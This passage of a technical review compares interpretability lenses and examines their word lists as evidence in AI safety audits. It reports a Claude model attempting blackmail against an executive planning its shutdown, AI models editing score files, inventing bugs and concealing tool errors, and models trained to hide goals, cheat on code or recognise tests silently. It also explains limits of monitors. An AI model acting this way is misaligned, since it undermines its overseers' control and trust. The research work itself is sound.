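*JLence* concludes that the effect was not selective, because reasoning declined about equally whether J-lens or random directions were removed. However, removing the J-lens directions hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions hurt automatic abilities more, so the effect could still have been partly selective. This experiment also used the same directions for every input, whereas the one on Claude chose new directions for each input. When *JLence* chose new directions for each input in the Qwen models, reasoning did not collapse. The paper suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models, but no one has run the same experiment on an open model large enough to test this.

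In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the directions play a causal role. They combined J-lens directions for words expressing doubt and certainty in three open reasoning models. Adding the resulting directions could make the models hesitate even on simple questions. Their uncertainty score also identified wrong answers better than established methods did, but it multiplies the J-lens signal by the entropy of the model's predictions, so the result doesn't show how much the J-lens contributed.

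### Two ways to improve the matrix

The standard J-lens gives every pair of positions equal weight. Yan and colleagues instead kept only the pairs in which the earlier position most strongly affects the later one, as measured by the squared size of the derivative. They fitted each version on the same 200 examples and counted the combinations of layer and position at which Qwen3-8B's intermediate was in the top ten.

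| Share of pairs kept | Average count | Two-step questions | Multilingual | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 | 40.1 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 18.6 | 15.6 | 38.5 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 | 48.4 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 | 47.4 | 18.3 |
| 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 | 31.6 | 11.8 |

Keeping 20% raised the average by 18%, mostly from gains on multilingual prompts and arithmetic, but did not help with two-step questions. The gain may come from words staying on the list for longer rather than from intermediates that the standard lens missed. The average number of consecutive final layers that matched the next token also rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00.

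Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, change how the derivatives pass through each layer. They noticed that J-lens lists in early layers were mostly noise and suspected that errors build up as the calculation works backwards from the output. Their version makes three changes:

- It holds the norm's divisor fixed. Doubling a vector normally doubles the divisor too, so the ordinary derivative along the vector itself is zero.
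- It treats the factor $\sigma(x)$ in the activation function $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
- It halves the derivatives where two values multiply. If 3 times 2 gives 6, multiplying each factor by its ordinary derivative gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Halving the derivatives brings the total back to 6.

In each case, multiplying the inputs by their new coefficients reproduces the actual output. The matrix therefore measures how much each input contributes to the output rather than the effect of a small change, so the usual justification for the J-lens does not fully apply. The R-lens keeps the same final norm and unembedding, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, so it is still limited to the same vocabulary of single tokens.

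The R-lens often showed concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the word "sushi" at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan", "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. On pass@10 averaged over layers, the R-lens did better on every model except the smallest standard model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a design that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks). The advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

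To check whether the models used these directions, Blank and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate answer on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all models, removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit lens directions. The same was true of most models when the directions were removed only from the first half of the layers. This is good evidence that the early layers of these models contain usable concepts that the average derivative misses, at least for simple associations such as sushi and Japan.

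The size of the R-lens's advantage over the J-lens on DeepSeek is less certain. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which publishes matching matrices for eight models, reports that the team tried several R-lens settings on DeepSeek and one other mixture-of-experts model and kept the best. They did no similar search for the J-lens. If the team chose the settings using the same prompts as in the comparison, part of the advantage comes from that choice.

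Another variant, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, also keeps one matrix per layer and changes only the method for estimating it, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

### Size, architecture or the choice of test

The table compares the results that bear most directly on the disagreement.

| Model | Fitting text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 30 to 150 sequences | Rank of next token | Logit lens better at 33 of 34 layers |
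| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 passages | Six sets of known intermediates | J-lens better on all six |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Small sample | Next-token agreement | Logit lens equal or better in middle layers |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small sample | Next-token agreement | J-lens better in middle to late layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | Small sample | Next-token agreement | J-lens better in later middle layers |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 passages | New intermediates and swaps | Mixed |

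Llama and OLMo are missing because their published lenses come without comparable scores. *jspace-lenses* provides matrices for Llama 3.1 8B fitted on 1,000 prompts, and the OLMo lenses cover 24 stages of training, but neither release includes results from a test on known intermediates. *jspace lenses*, a separate collection with four Gemma 4 models, includes a classifier that uses J-lens readouts to predict wrong answers. The classifier works moderately well across the Gemma models, but the collection includes no comparison with the logit lens. Ostrow and colleagues found that J-lens directions in several open models had more consistent effects than random directions. This confirms that the method selects directions with consistent effects, as intended, but does not test whether the words it assigns to them are correct.

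The choice of test explains most of the disagreement. The logit lens wins clearly only at predicting the next token or the few tokens after it. The J-lens did better in the only full comparison on the original intermediates, even though the model was small. The best support for this explanation comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the better lens changed with the prompts.

Model size has a less consistent effect. The J-lens's next-token agreement improved relative to the logit lens from Qwen2.5-1.5B to 7B. In GPT-2 medium, however, its future-token predictions became worse relative to the logit lens for tokens further ahead, which did not happen in GPT-2 small. The R-lens's advantage over the J-lens mostly grew with model size, but that comparison doesn't show how either lens would do on GPT-2.

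The J-lens probably did so badly on GPT-2 in particular because of the model's architecture and training. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and a few coordinates dominate the J-lens matrix. Nobody seems to have tested whether the J-lens finds known intermediates in GPT-2, which would separate these explanations. Misspelled words would be a good first test, because GPT-2 may not be able to answer the two-step questions. The test should leave out the first positions when fitting the matrix and include the version with the added identity, so that a failure would not just be caused by the dominant coordinates.

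## Word lists as evidence in safety audits

Safety auditors look for facts about a model that its ordinary answers may not reveal, such as whether it has a hidden goal or recognizes that someone is testing it. A word list is useful if auditors discover such facts more often with it than without it. Researchers can measure this only when they already know the fact, so most of the evidence comes from models they trained to hide something.

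### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The "Taboo" models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never say it. Other versions of Gemma answer as if the user were a woman, or in some versions a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard text encoding, but won't reveal the instruction.

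The auditor, a smaller language model, read one prompt and the reply, either alone or with a word list, and guessed the secret. For the Taboo models, the list contained the logit lens's top 100 tokens at the markers that open the model's turn. For the gender models, it contained the top 200 tokens at first-person pronouns in the user's prompt. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender, and five guesses at the encoded instruction.

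On everyday prompts, such as a request for a hint, the lists raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took lists from the models before they were trained to keep secrets. These lists did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. The exception was Llama, which could already decode some Base64. The gain therefore came from what the training had changed, not just from giving the auditor more words related to the prompt.

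Even a successful list can be hard to interpret. When a user asked the "gold" model for a clue, "gold" came first on the list, and "bullion" and several translations of "gold" appeared further down. But the second, third and fourth entries were all forms of "sorry", and "Unfortunately" came 14th. The model gave a hint about something that is both a metal and a color, without apologizing. "Sorry" is a plausible first word for a reply, and the logit lens is supposed to show likely next words. An auditor who did not know about the secret word could have concluded from the list that the model was about to refuse.

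The auditor in the experiment already knew from its instructions that the model had a secret word and that the top tokens "often represent the exact secret word itself". The experiment therefore shows that a list can help answer a question the auditor already has, but not that the list would have led anyone to ask it.

The gender lists were more ambiguous. When a user asked the male-user model directly for their gender, "masculinity" ranked 30th, "female" 36th and "male" 41st. Cywiński and colleagues report that the highest-ranked gendered words consistently matched the right gender, and suggest that words for the other gender appear because the model represents the two genders similarly.

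They also ranked tokens by the cosine between the state and each token's input vector. This worked about as well as the logit lens for the female-user model, but for the male-user model it often put female words above male ones. Gemma 2 9B uses one matrix for input and output, so only the final norm's gain and the lengths of the token vectors can make the two rankings differ. These two factors were enough to change which gender the list seemed to indicate.

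### Questioning the model instead

When a prompt demanded the secret outright, the model could refuse without using the secret internally, and the lists were less helpful. For the gender and Base64 models, the lists still worked better than reading the reply alone, but prefilling worked much better. In prefilling, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Prefilling and a variant in which the model wrote the user's next message both had success rates above 90%.

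How well prefilling works depends on the opening words. In preliminary tests on the gender models, success rates for ten openings ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and the researchers used the best one in the main experiment. They also tried several layers for the Gemma word lists before choosing which to use, so both approaches benefited from some tuning.

All the methods largely failed when the researchers demanded a Taboo model's secret word in the prompt. When they prefilled the reply, the model often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". The success rate rose sharply when they prefilled the reply and asked for the word in another language. They think training had suppressed the English token for "gold" but left the concept accessible through other tokens.

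Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools more broadly using *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Their auditor was an agent that could choose its own prompts and use various tools. It did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways, although tools for reading the model's internals sometimes helped. Tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often did not make the agent more successful. Word lists could easily have this problem, since a list that contains the right word helps only if the auditor picks that word out.

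People also have difficulty drawing conclusions from these word lists. At a workshop held by Lincroft and colleagues, philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on prompts of their own, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student gave the model a series of pairs ending in "actor: actress, pilot:", and "steward" ranked high in several layers before the model's final prediction, "co", presumably for "copilot". This could reflect a gender stereotype, or only an association between pilots and cabin crew. The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion from it.

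### Traces of narrow training

Models that researchers train to hide something may be easier to read than models that acquire a hidden goal in some other way. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without any conversations unrelated to the secret. They later concluded that this had made reading the activations unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. For the final version, they added at least ten unrelated examples for every example involving the secret.

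The correction is a reason for caution about the team's first paper on such a model. That paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), found both questioning and interpretability methods effective.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject, using random text unrelated to it. The difference on the first few tokens was enough to identify the subject. When they added this difference to the activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the trace, which they suspect comes from overfitting.

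This makes one of the Jacobian lens's most striking results harder to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested the lens on a model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models prefer this, and it conceals the reason. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens, even when the model was asked what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens showed neither word for the trained model.

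The result is impressive because an auditor would probably not have thought of reward models without the list. But the words appear even on a multiplication question, which would also be expected if narrow training had left a trace. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls the result very impressive but worries that such training can make a model think about its narrow subject all the time. Diluting the training data, as Cywiński and colleagues did, would show how much of the signal depends on narrow training.

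### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually check for this recognition by reading the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% against 11.0%), but identified tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%).

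In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a model for which they could label individual prompts. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add "§" to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to do this without discussing the test or the symbol in its reasoning. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in under 1% of answers.

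The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They fitted every method on the original Qwen model, so none had any information about what the symbol meant. For the J-lens, they compared the probability of a list $E$ of evaluation words with that of a list $D$ of words about ordinary use:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean}_{\ell}\Big[\log \sum_{t\in E}P_\ell(t) \;-\; \log\sum_{t\in D}P_\ell(t)\Big]$$

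Here $P_\ell(t)$ is the J-lens's probability for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and the average covers layers 24 to 58 of 64. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen answer with the symbol has a higher score than a randomly chosen answer without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All figures are for the position just before the model starts reasoning. The probe is the best of ten directions the researchers tested.

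| Prompts | J-lens, original word list | J-lens, extended word lists | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with signs of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with signs of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

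The original list, which Donnelly and colleagues took from Gurnee and colleagues, has two evaluation words, "fictional" and "simulation", and unrelated control words such as "bicycle". The extended lists compare words such as "exam", "benchmark" and "graded" with words such as "customer", "production" and "everyday". The results in both columns come from the same lens applied to the same activations, so they differ only because of the choice of words.

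Suppose the J-lens gives "exam" a probability of 0.04 and "fictional" 0.001 on a multiple-choice question, and swaps the two probabilities on an invented story about blackmail. A list with only "exam" would rank the question above the story, and a list with only "fictional" would do the opposite. The lists would be measuring different kinds of recognition, so neither ranking would show that the lens had misread the model.

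This probably explains some of the original list's poor performance. The symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model wrote that the question looked like a test question, but not where it wrote that the user might be testing its behavior. Words like "exam" fit the first kind of comment better than "fictional" does.

The J-lens's AUC of 0.717 is also probably too high. It comes from the best of 22 scoring methods at the best of 11 positions, and Donnelly and colleagues chose both using the same four sets of prompts on which they calculated the score. They compared the trained probes with 12 neutral directions, whose 95th percentile had a median AUC of 0.692 at the same position. The best trained probe scored below that and the J-lens slightly above it, but a proper control for the J-lens would use random word lists of the same size and allow as many attempts.

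A word list can separate the two groups almost perfectly without detecting any recognition of a test. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, the extended lists scored 0.975 and the original list scored 0.022, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. The model had not yet read the question at that point, so the lists were only distinguishing the opening words.

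A direction can also pass a causal test without being a reliable detector of the symbol. When the researchers added one of the other probe directions to the activations on WildChat prompts, the share of answers containing the symbol rose from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.9%. But as a detector on the same prompts, at the position and layer the researchers used, that direction had an AUC of 0.477, no better than guessing.

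Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods detects the model's recognition reliably. Some errors may come from the label, because the symbol rarely appeared on safety tests, even those that the original Qwen model had often suspected were tests. The model may also recognize a test only once it has begun reasoning, in which case an earlier reading could not detect that recognition. However, the signs of a test were fairly obvious in this experiment, and models that recognize subtler signs would probably be harder to read.

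### Audits of Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to six scenarios from audits of Claude models. When Claude read that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, words such as "leverage" appeared in the word lists before it had written anything. In other cases, Claude invented a software bug, edited a score file or replaced a tool's wrong output without disclosing it, and words like "fake", "manipulation" and "secret" appeared around the relevant steps. These examples show that the lists can contain relevant words at the right moment, but not how often the same words appear in harmless transcripts.

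To test the role of such words in the blackmail scenario, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens related to artificial scenarios, including "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". The share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but suspects its size is misleading. Removing a token's direction makes the model less likely to write that token, and a model that never writes "this is a test" may then reason differently. Researchers could test this by forbidding the same tokens in the output without changing the activations. If blackmail rose just as much, the change in what Claude wrote would be enough to explain the result.

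Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for choosing transcripts to review but do not claim it is sufficient as a monitor. A harmful behavior that training has made automatic might bypass the J-lens directions, as sentiment classification and some factual recall seem to. A plan might also depend on a concept with no single-token name.

Nanda thinks the lens is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The false positives Nanda expects would be a particular problem when the behavior being monitored is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts involve deception, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 9 deceptive transcripts and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. The monitor could still save reviewers time, but a warning alone would be weak evidence that a transcript involves deception.

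Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated auditing agent. According to Nanda, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders. In some settings, it matched natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, but was much worse at finding reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. Nanda suggests that a single token such as "reward" may be too ambiguous to identify reward hacking. The reference answers for these cases may also be wrong, because they relied on natural language autoencoders.

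### Interpreting "fake" and "secretly"

The word "fake" referred to different things in several of the Claude audits, and the word list did not show who was deceiving whom. In the blackmail scenario, "fake" seemed to refer to the situation itself. In another case, it referred to search results that the auditor had fabricated, and in a third, to a bug that Claude was inventing.

Another example from Gurnee and colleagues shows what evidence is needed to confirm or reject such a reading. They examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from documents describing ways to cheat and then through reinforcement learning. A user asked it to write a function that checks whether a credit card number is valid. The researchers forced the reply to begin with "I", and at that word the J-lens's top tokens included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "hidden". An auditor might conclude from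 these words that the model was planning to sabotage the code.

**The topic of the prompt** could explain some of these words, since people often mention credit cards together with fraud. To test this, an auditor can give the same prompt to a model without the special training, and give the trained model prompts on other topics. The comparison model's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt" instead. The trained model's list included words about deception across 40 coding prompts, but not on prompts unrelated to coding. The topic of credit cards is therefore not the main cause.

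The words might also be **an association left over from training**. They were already common after the model read the documents, before reinforcement learning rewarded any cheating. Reinforcement learning then strengthened them, which is harder to explain by the documents' vocabulary alone. A better check would be to train another model on documents that use the same words but describe a model that reports hidden flaws to its users. If "secretly" still appeared on coding prompts, it would not be a sign of bad intentions.

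The J-lens ranks words that the model may write now or later, so "fake" could appear in the list because the model is about to write something harmless, such as a suggestion to test the function with fake card numbers. Auditors can check this by letting the model complete the reply many times and looking at how it uses the word. They should also read the list without the forced "I", which is an unusual way to begin a coding answer. The signal was weaker when Gurnee and colleagues averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own replies.

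If none of these explanations accounts for the words, **a belief or an intention** becomes more plausible. If the model has one, its code should contain hidden flaws more often when the words rank high, and removing the words' J-lens directions should make the flaws less common without making the model worse at programming. Removing unrelated J-lens directions of similar strength, or forbidding the words in the output, should not have the same effect.

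The auditor would still need to find out whose deception the word refers to. One way is to ask the model to review code that a colleague has secretly sabotaged, using a prompt that avoids "secretly" and its synonyms. If "secretly" ranks just as high on that prompt, its appearance on the credit card prompt can't by itself show that the model intends to deceive the user.
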